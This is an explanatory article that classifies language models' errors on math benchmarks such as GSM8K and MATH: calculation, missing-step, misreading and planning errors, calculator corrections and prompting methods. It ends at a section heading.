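# Calculation slips and reasoning errors: how language models' wrong answers to math problems are classified

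## Wrong answers, written steps and the main kinds of error

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it works through a math problem in writing, it can make the same kinds of mistakes as a student. It may multiply wrongly, leave out a step, answer a different question from the one asked, or choose a method that cannot work. Since at least 2021, researchers have collected, classified and counted these wrong solutions, partly to find out which errors a calculator would fix and partly to learn what a network can compute by itself.

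### Chains of thought

The steps that a model writes before its final answer are called its chain of thought. The term comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which defines it as a series of intermediate steps in natural language that lead to the final output. In one of the paper's examples, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A model answered 27 when asked for the number of apples straight away. When the prompt included a similar problem solved in steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, the correct answer.

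A network does a fixed amount of work per token, so a longer solution gives it more computation. That alone does not explain the gain in accuracy. When Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots instead of the steps, with as many dots as the needed equation had characters, accuracy was about the same as without any steps. Putting the steps after the answer did not help either. The content of the steps and their position before the answer therefore both matter, so a fault in the steps is a plausible cause of a wrong answer. It is not a certain cause, because Wei and colleagues leave open which computations inside the network actually support an answer.

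### GSM8K and MATH

Most of the error counts rest on two problem sets. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems written by people, with about 1,000 reserved for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. In a typical one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people. A bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every problem in the set.

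MATH, introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), is much harder. It contains 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing, divided into seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. In one easy problem, Tom has a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the solver must find how many different pairs he can choose. The arithmetic is trivial, but the solver has to notice that a pair of yellow marbles must be counted separately.

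On both sets a program checks only the final answer. In MATH, it tidies up the formatting and compares the boxed answer at the end of the solution with the reference answer. This is quick, but a solution can reach the right number by bad reasoning. Wei and colleagues read 50 GSM8K solutions with correct answers and found two that had reached them by coincidence. A right answer can also fail the comparison because the model has written −√2 + 1 where the reference has 1 − √2. To catch such cases, Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*, an evaluation on the hardest MATH problems, grades answers with a string comparison, symbolic algebra and another language model. Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, screened out equivalent answers before sorting 583 apparent failures on MATH by hand, and still found 15 in which the model was right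 or the reference was wrong.

### Computing inside the network and handing the computation over

When a model writes "14 × 12 = 168", the network produces the 168 as it produces any other text, by predicting what comes next. No separate arithmetic unit checks it. Vals AI's *MATH 500*, a leaderboard that uses 500 MATH problems, includes a solution with an addition error. The model correctly reduced a trigonometric sum to 3 plus three squared cotangents, whose values it gave as about 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031. It then gave their total as approximately 8 instead of 8.998, so it boxed 11 instead of the correct answer, 12.

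Another program can do the arithmetic instead. The more thorough method is code execution, in which the model writes a program and an interpreter runs it. A simpler method is to give the model a calculator. Cobbe and colleagues marked every calculation in their training solutions with a special notation, and whenever a trained model used that notation at test time, a calculator filled in the value in place of the model's own output. With the calculator, a model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) trained to write out its steps solved 20.6% of the GSM8K test problems, against 5.2% when it was trained to answer directly. It still failed on nearly four problems in five, so arithmetic cannot have been its main difficulty unless it often failed to use the notation.

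### One problem, four wrong solutions

In an invented example problem, a school buys 14 boxes of 12 pencils. The teachers keep 28 pencils and share the rest equally among 20 pupils. How many pencils does each pupil get? The school buys 168 pencils, 140 remain for the pupils, and each pupil gets 7. Here are four ways to get this problem wrong.

| Written solution | Answer | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The school has 14 × 12 = 148 pencils. After the teachers take theirs, 148 − 28 = 120 remain. 120 ÷ 20 = 6. | 6 | Calculation error |
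| The school has 14 × 12 = 168 pencils, and the teachers keep 28 of them. 168 ÷ 20 = 8.4. | 8.4 | Missing-step error |
| The school has 14 × 12 = 168 pencils. The teachers bring 28 more, which makes 168 + 28 = 196. 196 ÷ 20 = 9.8. | 9.8 | Misreading error |
| After the teachers take 28 of the 168 pencils, 140 remain for the 20 pupils. To find one pupil's share, divide by the number of boxes: 140 ÷ 14 = 10. | 10 | Planning error |

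A calculation error is a step that has the right expression for the problem but the wrong value for it. An example is writing 14 × 12 = 148 when 14 × 12 is the correct product to compute. In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) distinguish errors by their position in the equation. Calculation errors are on the right-hand side, while mistaken operands and operators are on the left.

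A solution has a missing-step error if adding one omitted step would make it right. The pencil solution mentions the teachers' 28 pencils but never subtracts them. Adding that subtraction and carrying the new value forward gives the correct answer, 7.

A misreading error comes from misinterpreting the problem, here as saying that the teachers contribute pencils. Many papers call this semantic misunderstanding. A model can misread the question as well as the facts. *Logic Contrastive Reasoning with Lightweight Large Language Model for Math Word Problems* (2024) gives an example in which a model calculates Zachary's push-ups and crunches when the question is about David's.

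A model makes a planning error when it reads the problem correctly but chooses the wrong thing to compute, or the wrong method or theorem to use. In the last solution in the table, the model gets every fact right but divides by the wrong quantity. On competition problems, planning errors usually consist of applying a theorem where its conditions do not hold.

Some wrong solutions fit more than one class in the table. Suppose a model writes only "14 × 12 = 168, and 168 ÷ 20 = 8.4." The numbers are the same as in the missing-step solution, but the remark about the teachers is gone. The model may have processed the sentence about the 28 pencils and failed to subtract them, or it may have missed that sentence and solved the problem as if the teachers kept nothing. The text fits a missing-step error and a misreading error equally well, so researchers need a convention to choose between them. Wei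 and colleagues classified solutions by the smallest change that would make them correct, which would make this one a missing-step error. A researcher who classifies solutions by their earliest error might well call it a misreading. Others count a solution in more than one class. Yoshida and colleagues did this, and their class totals add up to 634 for 583 problems.

### Pupils' errors, slips and mistakes

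Teachers met these difficulties long before language models existed. In 1977 Newman, an education researcher in Australia, published a method for analysing errors, which *Implications of Newman Research* (Ellerton and Clements, 1992) describes in detail. To solve a word problem, a pupil must read it, comprehend it, transform it into a mathematical strategy, apply the process skills the strategy requires, and encode the answer in an acceptable written form. An interviewer takes the pupil through the problem again and makes one request for each stage, asking them to read the question aloud, say what they must find, name a method, show the working, and write down the answer. The first stage at which the pupil fails determines the class of the error.

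Three of Newman's stages correspond closely to the classes above. Comprehension failures are misreadings, transformation failures are planning errors, and failures of process skill are mostly calculation errors. Models also make encoding errors, where they work out the answer and then copy it wrongly. *Teaching Autoregressive Language Models Complex Tasks By Demonstration* (2021) includes an early hand count of errors by a model that worked through division problems digit by digit. Of its 91 wrong answers, 44 were correct until the model had to write out the final remainder.

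Newman studied 124 low-achieving sixth-graders, and almost half of their errors came before they needed any process skills, with 13% at reading, 22% at comprehension and 12% at transformation. Ellerton and Clements combined five later studies from Papua New Guinea, India, Malaysia and Thailand and found that over 60% of first breakdowns came at those early stages. Among Melbourne pupils in grades 10 and 11, however, the figure was about 15%. The mix of errors evidently depends as much on who is solving the problems as on the problems themselves, and the same is likely true of models.

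Error percentages also depend on the counting rule. In *Mapping Cognitive Breakdown in Mixed Integer Operations*, Septiani and Firmansyah (2026) applied Newman's stages to 23 Indonesian pupils but kept counting errors after the first breakdown. All 23 got 3 × (−5) − 4 + (−5) wrong, and each was given a comprehension, a transformation, a process and an encoding error for it. Percentages calculated this way are hardly comparable with Newman's.

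Psychologists who study human error make a different distinction, between slips and mistakes. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defines a slip as an action that the person did not intend, and treats faulty problem solving as a separate subject. James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, describes a slip as a failure to execute a plan and a mistake as a failure of the plan itself. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, whereas one who adjusts a dose with the wrong formula has made a mistake. Competition mathematicians also make slips. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 MATH problems to a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad, who had to calculate by hand and missed two, both through small arithmetic errors.

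Calculation errors are not always slips, and errors in the other classes are not always mistakes. Norman lists skipped steps among the slips, while Reason points out that an omission can arise in forming a plan, remembering it, carrying it out or checking it, which is one reason the missing-step class has unclear boundaries. No one has access to a model's intentions, so a model's slip is better defined as an occasional failure to do something it can usually do. The way to detect one is to run the problem again. Similarly, when a pupil got the answer right on a second attempt, Newman's interviewers looked into carelessness or lack of motivation as the cause. Ellerton and Clements note that a careless error can occur at any stage. A model likewise makes a slip when it misreads a sentence once in twenty attempts, but not when it fails at the same long multiplication every time.

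### Why the class of an error matters

Researchers classify errors because each class suggests a different remedy. Ellerton and Clements objected to schools drilling pupils in the four operations when the pupils' real difficulty was with the wording. White, in *Newman's Error Analysis' impact upon numeracy and literacy*, credits Newman's method with showing teachers where to direct their efforts. *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983) uses a classification of slips to work out how to design systems that cause fewer of them.

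The same reasoning applies to language models. An interpreter should remove calculation errors, but it will still add 28 to 168 if the model misreads the problem and puts a plus sign in the program. Having the model restate the problem's conditions first might prevent misreadings, and asking for a full plan before any arithmetic might prevent missing steps. Planning errors probably need a better-trained model. Majority voting, in which the model solves the problem many times and the most common answer is chosen, can correct slips of any class, but not an error that the model makes every time.

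### What the strongest models still get wrong

Error counts go out of date as models improve, and recent models make few errors on MATH and GSM8K. In 2021 the models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH. By 9 January 2026 Gemini 3 Pro had scored 96.4% on the 500 MATH problems that Vals AI uses, and Vals AI has stopped running new models on them. Zhang et al. (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, measured GPT-5 at 97.4% on GSM8K. Newer models are tested on harder problems. Epoch AI's *AI in math* ranks GPT-6 Astra first on mathematics benchmarks in September 2026, and reports that a quarter of the mathematics preprints posted in August acknowledged the use of AI.

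Part of the remaining gap on GSM8K comes from faulty questions. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) examined 300 of the questions, removed 26 as badly written and corrected the reference answer to one more. In one of the removed questions, a farmer starts with ten stalls and ends with twenty, with no explanation. Vendrow and colleagues also found genuine failures mixed in with those caused by bad questions, so the leading models of early 2025 still made some mistakes on grade-school problems. But these failures are too few to give reliable percentages for each class of error. The large error counts come from the models of 2022 to 2024, or from smaller open models such as Llama-3.3-70B, which produced the 583 failures that Yoshida and colleagues sorted.

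## Fifty wrong GSM8K answers sorted by the repair they need

Many later classifications derive from an appendix to the paper that introduced the term "chain of thought". Wei and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen wrong solutions to GSM8K problems, all produced by LaMDA, a Google language model with 137 billion parameters. Each prompt contained eight problems with step-by-step solutions, followed by the new problem. LaMDA answered 14.3% of the 1,319 test problems correctly, so the 50 solutions are a sample of roughly 1,130 wrong ones.

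The model always chose the token it gave the highest probability, so running the same prompt again would have produced the same text. It is therefore impossible to tell from these 50 solutions which errors were slips and which the model would make however often it tried.

### The repair criterion

Wei and colleagues remark that classes are hard to design because a chain of thought can go wrong in many ways. They sorted solutions by the repair needed because they wanted to know how to improve the model. A solution that only needs a value recomputed belongs in a different class from one that needs an extra step. The sorting does not consider what caused the error inside the network.

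If this criterion were applied loosely, every error would look minor, because anyone can "repair" a wrong solution by writing the correct equation at the end. Wei and colleagues therefore required the repaired solution to have completely correct reasoning, not only a correct answer. The table gives their four classes, with counts derived from the published percentages and 95% intervals calculated from those counts by Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

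| Class | Repair | Solutions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator error only | Recompute the values | 4 | 8% | 3–19% |
| Symbol mapping error | Change the equations but not the words | 8 | 16% | 8–29% |
| One step missing | Add a single step | 11 | 22% | 13–35% |
| Substantial edits needed | Rewrite much of the solution | 27 | 54% | 40–67% |

A solution in the "calculator error only" class has calculation errors and no other fault. In the paper's example, Dan plants 3 rose bushes with 25 roses each, and every rose has 8 thorns. LaMDA correctly set up 3 × 25 × 8 but gave the product as 300 instead of 600.

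A symbol mapping error is a wrong number or symbol in an equation whose surrounding words are right. In one problem, Jill earns $20 an hour as a teacher and $30 an hour as a cheerleading coach. She works 50 weeks a year, teaching for 35 hours and coaching for 15 hours each week. LaMDA correctly multiplied the 35 teaching hours by 50 weeks, but for the coaching hours it wrote 15 × 30, using the hourly wage instead of the number of weeks. Since it got the teaching hours right, it evidently had a workable method and failed to apply it the second time.

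In the example of a missing step, Kelian has one recipe with 20 instructions and another with twice as many. LaMDA worked out that the second recipe has 40 instructions and gave 40 as the total. Adding the first recipe's 20 would have given the correct answer, 60. The class covers only solutions that lack exactly one step.

The remaining 27 solutions needed substantial edits. Almost all of them contained what Wei and colleagues call an error in semantic understanding, roughly a misreading. In one problem, Gretchen has 110 coins, with 30 more gold coins than silver. LaMDA's solution subtracted 30 from 110 and gave 80 silver coins and 30 gold. The correct numbers are 40 silver and 70 gold. Wei and colleagues attribute the failure to the model not understanding that 110 is the total and that it had to solve an equation.

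That diagnosis is open to dispute. Correct solutions usually start with the subtraction 110 − 30 = 80, and halving the 80 gives the number of silver coins. A lenient reader could call this a missing-step error, although the false statement about 80 silver coins would also have to be removed. Another reader might call it a planning error, if they think LaMDA interpreted the facts correctly but lacked a method for finding two numbers from their sum and difference. The scheme has no class for planning errors, so any that occurred are probably among the 27 solutions that needed substantial edits.

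Eight of the 27 were also incoherent, meaning that a statement did not follow from earlier ones or conflicted with basic world knowledge. For example, one problem describes a dance class in which 20% of the students take contemporary dance, 25% of the rest take jazz, and everyone else takes hip-hop. LaMDA described the hip-hop share as the hip-hop share minus the other two shares. It then wrote (25 + 20) − (25 + 20) = 100%, although the expression equals zero. The correct answer is 60%.

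### Why correcting the arithmetic saves so few solutions

Four of the 50 wrong solutions had only calculation errors, and another 17 (34%) combined calculation errors with other faults. Altogether, 21 solutions (42%) contained at least one calculation error, but correcting the arithmetic would have fixed only the first four.

Wei and colleagues ignored calculation errors when they assigned solutions to the other classes. In the problem about Jill's salary, for example, LaMDA calculated 15 × 30 = 450 when it should have multiplied 15 by 50. It then set up 20 × 1,750 + 30 × 450 and gave the result as $36,500. That expression equals $48,500, so a calculator alone would still have produced a wrong salary. Getting the correct $57,500 requires both replacing 15 × 30 with 15 × 50 and doing the arithmetic correctly. Some solutions in the symbol mapping and missing-step classes therefore need two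 repairs, even though each class is named for only one.

The 42% is the share of failed solutions in which LaMDA miscalculated somewhere, and the 8% is an estimate of the share that a perfect calculator would have corrected. A researcher who counts every error in a solution will get the first kind of figure.

The 54% should also be read with care, because it is the share of solutions that no small repair would fix. *Masked Thought* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites the analysis as showing that over half of GPT-3's errors come from misunderstanding the problem or from incoherent steps. The model was LaMDA 137B. The description of the errors is close, but Wei and colleagues wrote that "almost all" of the 27 solutions involved a misunderstanding, and leaving out even a few would bring the share below half.

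### Right answers with faulty reasoning

In the appendix, Wei and colleagues examine 50 correct LaMDA solutions and class only one as right by chance. In that problem, one-third of 36 penguins sunbathing in the snow go for a swim, another third go into a cave, and the solver must find how many are left. LaMDA calculated that each third was 12 penguins and answered 12, without working out how many were left. The answer was correct because the remaining third is also 12. If the fractions had been different, this would have been an ordinary missing-step error.

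The main text counts two solutions that reached the right answer by coincidence. The second is probably the one about Grandma Jones, who cuts five pies into eight pieces each and has 14 pieces left. The question asks how many pieces the guests took. LaMDA stated that the guests ate 14 pieces and that 26 were left, which reverses the two quantities, but its final answer of 26 matched the expected one. An earlier version of the paper printed this solution as an example of correct reasoning. The final version lists it as having correct arithmetic but inverted meaning, and its acknowledgements thank a reader for reporting a mistake in the manual analysis.

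Chen and colleagues found similar cases in their own models' output. In one, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bicycle trip, 20 miles from the start and 15 miles from the end. The model gave the distance between the stops as 40 miles and the distance from the second stop to the end as 25. It then answered 25, which is the correct distance between the stops.

Wei and colleagues point out that a model rarely gets a GSM8K problem right by chance, because it has to produce a number of its own. Faulty reasoning is much more likely to lead to the right answer on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

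### Errors that a larger model no longer makes

Wei and colleagues also analyzed errors by PaLM, a later family of Google models, to see which ones disappear with size. They sorted 45 wrong solutions from the 62-billion-parameter version into broader classes, counting 20 errors of semantic understanding, 18 missing-step errors and 7 others. Missing steps account for 40% of this sample, compared with 22% for LaMDA. Samples of 45 and 50 are barely large enough to distinguish those shares, and the two sets of classes are not identical.

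PaLM 540B, which has almost nine times as many parameters as the smaller model, solved a large portion of the problems on which that model had left out a step or misunderstood the question. Accuracy on the whole of GSM8K rose from 29.9% to 56.9%. The larger model must therefore have solved at least 27 of every 70 problems that the smaller one failed, and more if it failed any that the smaller one had solved.

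No one changed the prompting method or taught the model to look for missing steps, so neither kind of error is a fixed limit of models that write out their reasoning. The share of the repair that comes from size is less certain. If some of the 45 errors were slips, the 62B model might have avoided them with slightly different examples in the prompt. Retesting it with such examples would have given a baseline for the comparison.

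### Running the equations through a calculator

If some wrong answers need only a calculator to repair them, adding an external calculator should raise accuracy, and Wei and colleagues tested this on the whole test set. After a model had finished its chain of thought, a Python program evaluated the equations and substituted the correct values. The calculator that Cobbe and colleagues used instead supplied values while the model was still writing.

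Because the text is already complete, the program must carry each correction forward. In the pencil solution, it changes 14 × 12 = 148 to 14 × 12 = 168 and replaces 148 with 168 in the equations that follow. The next line becomes 168 − 28 = 140, so the program replaces the old result, 120, with 140 in the division by 20. The final answer changes from 6 to 7. The program finds the old numbers by string matching, or searching for the same characters.

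The table shows the accuracy of five models on GSM8K with and without this correction. UL2 is another Google model. GPT-3 and Codex come from OpenAI, and Codex was trained on program code. The last column gives the net share of failures that the calculator removed, which is the gain divided by the percentage of problems the model failed without it.

| Model | Chain of thought | With calculator | Gain in points | Gain as share of failures |
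|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 20B | 4.4% | 6.9% | 2.5 | 2.6% |
| LaMDA 137B | 14.3% | 17.8% | 3.5 | 4.1% |
| GPT-3 175B | 46.9% | 49.6% | 2.7 | 5.1% |
| PaLM 540B | 56.9% | 58.6% | 1.7 | 3.9% |
| Codex | 63.1% | 65.4% | 2.3 | 6.2% |

The calculator produces small gains for every model. The share of failures it corrects does not fall steadily as model accuracy rises. Codex solved more than four times as many problems as LaMDA, yet the calculator corrected a slightly larger share of Codex's failures. Increasing PaLM from 62 to 540 billion parameters added 27 points, while the calculator added 1.7. Having a model write a complete program for an interpreter brings a larger gain than correcting its finished equations.

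Correct arithmetic helped much more on easier problems. Many of the word problems in MAWPS take only one or two steps, such as adding 7 bottle caps to a box of 7. With the calculator, LaMDA's accuracy on MAWPS rose from 57.9% to 69.3%, which removed 27% of the failures. A plausible reason is that a one-step solution has little room for a second error, so correcting the calculation usually corrects the answer. A six-step GSM8K solution with a calculation error often contains other errors too. PaLM 540B gained almost nothing on MAWPS, where it already scored 93.3%.

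### A predicted gain of seven points and an observed gain of three

LaMDA failed on 85.7% of the GSM8K problems. If calculation errors alone caused 8% of those failures, a perfect calculator should have raised accuracy by about 6.9 points (0.08 × 85.7). The published figures all give a gain well below that. The paper's results table shows 3.5 points, and the appendix text gives a corrected accuracy of 17.3%, which implies a gain of 3.0. An earlier version of the paper reported a rise from 14.8% to 19.5%, or 4.7 points.

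The small sample is enough to explain the shortfall. The 8% comes from four of the 50 solutions, and its interval of roughly 3% to 19% corresponds to a gain of about 3 to 16 points. A gain of 3.5 points would mean that calculation errors alone caused about 4% of the failures, or two solutions in a typical sample of 50. At that rate, about one random sample in seven would contain four or more. The full test is better evidence of what this calculator achieved because it covers all 1,319 problems.

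The program may also have missed equations that a person would have corrected. String matching fails when a model writes a result one way and later refers to it in another, for example as a word or a rounded number. LaMDA also did not always write equations in a form that Python accepts. In a correct solution about a runner, it wrote "60 meters x 9" with no equals sign, which Python cannot evaluate with the unit included. Wei and colleagues do not report how many equations the program missed, so this is only a possible explanation.

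Correcting equations can also make a right answer wrong. Two of the 50 correct solutions that Wei and colleagues examined had sound reasoning but badly written equations. In one, a third of 60 seasonal workers quit, and LaMDA wrote 60 − 1/3 = 40. The number of workers was right, but a calculator evaluating the equation as written would change 40 to 59.67. In the other, LaMDA wrote 20 × 10 = 2 for a discount of 20 cents on each of 10 gallons, with the 2 in dollars. If the calculator made both kinds of solution wrong, and they made up 4% of LaMDA's right answers, accuracy would fall by about 0.6 percentage points.

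Such losses would explain why the calculator slightly lowered the accuracy of the three strongest models on ASDiv, another set of simple word problems. GPT-3 fell from 71.3% to 71.1%, Codex from 80.4% to 80.0% and PaLM 540B from 73.9% to 72.6%. Strong models make few calculation errors that the calculator could correct and give many right answers that it could spoil, so even occasional damage can outweigh the benefit.

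A calculator can also produce a right answer by accident. In one problem Wei and colleagues gave LaMDA, Mike scores 4 points in 20 minutes of ping pong and 25% more in the next 20. Asked for an equation with no written reasoning, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6. It took 25% of the minutes instead of adding 25% to the points. The expression equals 9, the correct total, so a calculator would have produced the right answer from the wrong method. The gain from adding a calculator therefore only approximates the number of solutions whose sole fault was arithmetic.

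### What later studies did with the classes

Chen and colleagues reused the calculator, missing-step, semantic and incoherent classes when they tested a training method that hides random parts of worked solutions. They did not keep a separate class for symbol mapping errors, so such an error can end up in one of the other classes. In one of their examples, James pays $600 for a diamond and $300 for gold, plus a 30% premium to have them made into a ring. The model calculated the premium as 30% of the diamond's price alone. Changing 600 to 900 in the calculation would repair the solution, and so would adding a step that totals the two prices. Chen and colleagues labelled it a missing-step error.

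Other researchers kept some of the category names but grouped the errors differently. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025), which examines the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning, keeps a "calculator error" class for simple numerical mistakes. Its "false rule" class covers both missing steps and misapplied operations, so missing steps are grouped with some errors that would count as planning errors in other schemes. Misreadings fall under "false premise".

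By 2024, parts of the original scheme rarely applied to stronger models' errors. *Scheherazade* (2024) reports a hand analysis of errors that GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, made on problems joined by conditions. It found no calculation errors and counted missing steps under a broader class called "wrong path". Misunderstandings were the largest class overall and the only one found for GPT-4o, while o1-preview's errors were more varied. The paper suggests that o1-preview understood the complicated conditions more often than GPT-4o and so more often reached the later steps, where it could make other errors.

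## Prompts written to prevent particular errors

If the error classes mark real differences between failures, an instruction aimed at one class should reduce errors in that class and leave the others roughly unchanged. In two studies, researchers counted calculation, missing-step and misreading errors on GSM8K before and after changing the prompt, so their results can be used to check this. A drop in only the targeted class would be good evidence that the class is distinct, but a drop in every class would be harder to interpret, because an instruction can also reduce errors it wasn't aimed at. For example, a written plan might prevent miscalculations by breaking a long calculation into short ones.

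### Asking for a plan

*Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compares three prompts on text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. The first, a common prompt, contains only the problem and the sentence "Let's think step by step." The other two are longer. One of them, the plan prompt, begins "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem," then tells the model to "carry out the plan and solve the problem step by step."

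The detailed prompt also asks the model to "extract relevant variables and their corresponding numerals" before planning, and to "calculate intermediate variables (pay attention to correct numerical calculation and commonsense)" while carrying out the plan. Wang and colleagues added the extraction to prevent missing steps, reasoning that a model that overlooks a quantity will probably also omit the step that uses it. The reminder about calculation is meant to prevent calculation errors. Only the words "understand the problem" address misreadings.

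The researchers drew 100 GSM8K problems at random, ran all three prompts on them, and put each wrong answer in one of three classes.

| Prompt | Wrong answers | Calculation | Missing step | Semantic misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 46 | 7 | 12 | 27 |
| Plan | 43 | 7 | 10 | 26 |
| Detailed plan | 39 | 5 | 7 | 27 |

The paper gives these counts as percentages of all 100 problems, including the ones the model solved. Of the 46 wrong answers under the step-by-step prompt, 15% were calculation errors, 26% were missing steps and 59% were semantic misunderstandings. Under the detailed prompt, the semantic share of wrong answers rises to 69%, although there are still 27 such errors. Someone who saw only the shares of wrong answers might conclude that the detailed prompt had made misreading worse.

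Taken at face value, the table shows that the prompts reduced calculation and missing-step errors, from a combined 19 to 12, but not semantic errors. Wang and colleagues conclude that their prompts help with the first two classes and leave semantic misunderstanding unsolved.

### A drop from 12 errors to 7

The evidence for the selective effect comes from only a few problems. All three prompts ran on the same 100 problems, so the best evidence would be how many problems lost a missing-step error and how many gained one, but the paper gives only totals. In the most favourable case, five problems lost such an error and none gained one. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all five would go the same way one time in 16. The drop of two calculation errors is weaker evidence. Combining the two classes gives a drop of seven, and in the most favourable case all seven changes would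 go the same way by chance one time in 64.

The steady semantic count is uncertain too. A rate of 27 in 100 has a 95% interval of about 19% to 36% by Wilson's method, so the true rate could have changed by several points without changing this count. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend Wilson's method or a Bayesian one for small tests. In their simulations with 100 items, the usual 95% error bars contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The usual formula also gives an interval of zero width when a model makes no errors.

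The full test set of 1,319 problems gives a better estimate of the effect. Accuracy was 56.4% with the step-by-step prompt, 58.2% with the plan prompt and 59.3% with the detailed one. The detailed prompt gained 2.9 points over the step-by-step prompt, compared with 7 in the sample of 100. If semantic errors stayed constant, the other two classes together fell by about three per 100 problems instead of seven. The detailed prompt gained more on five other sets of math problems, between 5.8 and 8 points, but Wang and colleagues did not classify the errors there.

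It is also hard to credit a particular instruction with a particular reduction. One instruction meant to prevent missing steps lowered accuracy when used without the others. When the prompt asked the model to extract the variables and then solve the problem step by step, with no plan, accuracy on GSM8K fell by almost six points, to 50.5%. Small changes in wording also matter. Replacing "devise a plan" with "make a complete plan" in an otherwise almost identical prompt raised accuracy from 58.7% to 59.3%, a gain about half as large as the difference between the plan prompt and the detailed prompt.

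### Restating the problem before solving it

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving >97% on GSM8K*, set out to reduce the semantic errors that the plan prompts had left. Their method, Deeply Understanding the Problems (DUP), has three stages:

1. The model extracts the core question from the problem.
2. It lists the information that is relevant to that question.
3. It receives the original problem again, with the list and the core question as a hint, and solves it step by step.

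In the pencil problem, the core question is how many pencils each pupil gets. The list should include the 14 boxes of 12 that the school buys, the 28 pencils the teachers keep, and the 20 pupils who share the rest. A model that has written "the teachers keep 28" is less likely to add the 28 later. But if it misreads the sentence while making the list, the hint will contain the same mistake.

With GPT-4, the method raised accuracy on GSM8K from 94.6% to 97.1%, a record at the time, and cut the number of wrong answers from about 71 to 38. Zhong and colleagues did not classify GPT-4's errors, so readers cannot tell from this result which kinds disappeared. They classified the errors of a weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on 300 GSM8K problems, first using GPT-3.5 to sort them and then sorting the same errors by hand.

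| Class | By hand, step by step | By hand, DUP | Model judge, step by step | Model judge, DUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic misunderstanding | 64 | 39 | 54 | 33 |
| Calculation | 6 | 2 | 18 | 9 |
| Missing step | 12 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 82 | 44 | 82 | 44 |

In the hand count, semantic errors fell by 39%, calculation errors by 67% and missing steps by 75%. DUP was designed to reduce semantic errors, but they fell by the smallest proportion, and their share of the wrong answers rose from 78% to 89%. They account for 25 of the 38 errors removed only because they were so common at the start. If the prompt had removed 38 errors by cutting every class by the same proportion, about 30 of them would have been semantic.

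Zhong and colleagues suggest that more information about the problem leads to more accurate steps. This is plausible, since a model that lists the teachers' 28 pencils is more likely to subtract them. Wang and colleagues reasoned similarly in their detailed plan prompt, which has the model extract quantities to prevent missing steps. The two groups used much the same instruction against different classes of error, so a lower count in either class cannot show that the instruction worked for the intended reason.

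### Error counts that do not match the accuracies

The fall from 64 semantic errors to 39 is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the two counts came from separate sets of problems, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The fall from six calculation errors to two could easily be due to chance.

More seriously, the sample does not fit the paper's own results for the full test. On all 1,319 problems, DUP raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 78.9% to 82.3%, or about 45 fewer wrong answers. The sample of 300 shows 38 fewer. If both sets of figures came from the same runs, DUP reduced wrong answers on the other 1,019 problems by only about seven.

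The figures for Coin Flip, a set of 500 puzzles about whether a coin is still heads up, contradict each other. The error analysis lists 31 failures among 300 puzzles with the step-by-step prompt, but an accuracy of 94.4% on the whole set means only 28 failures in all 500. The error counts must come from different runs or a different version of the baseline. They are still evidence that DUP reduces more than one class of error, but they probably exaggerate the reductions.

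### What falls into the semantic class

In both studies the three classes add up to the total number of wrong answers, so any failure that was neither a miscalculation nor a missing step had to count as semantic, unless the researchers broadened one of the other two classes to include it. The semantic class is therefore partly a catch-all, and Wang and colleagues describe it as "other errors" in understanding the problem and in the coherence of the reasoning steps.

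Zhong and colleagues attribute the three classes to Wei and colleagues, whose scheme had four classes and grouped errors by the repair they needed. The three-class version has no class for symbol mapping errors, which were 16% of LaMDA's failures, or for planning errors. A reader using only these three classes would probably label the pencil solution that divides by the number of boxes a semantic misunderstanding.

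Studies also differ in what they include in the class. Zhong and colleagues told the model judge to define it as misunderstanding or a lack of common-sense concepts, and to group hallucinations with missing steps. Chen and colleagues count incoherent steps separately. *Scheherazade* includes cases in which a model treats the condition in "if there are 17 ripe oranges" as a fact and works backward from it, which others might call a logical error.

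One of the examples for DUP fits its error label only loosely. A party has 10 tables with 6 chairs each, 11 people are sitting down, and the question is how many chairs are empty. The printed step-by-step solution finds that there are 60 chairs but does not subtract the 11 that are taken. By the repair criterion this is a missing-step error, but Zhong and colleagues attribute the corrected answer to better understanding.

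A category for errors that fit nowhere else tends to be large and to persist under prompts that target specific faults. In the plan study, the 26 or 27 semantic errors under each prompt may have been misreadings, but they could also have been a mixture of unrelated failures.

DUP offers a way to separate misreadings from later errors. Its first two stages, which extract the question and the facts, resemble the part of Newman's interview in which a pupil says what the question asks. If the extracted question and facts are correct and the answer is still wrong, the model probably erred in planning or execution. If an extracted fact is wrong, the model has misread the problem. Zhong and colleagues do not report comparing the extractions with the final answers in this way.

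### Is misreading the main limit?

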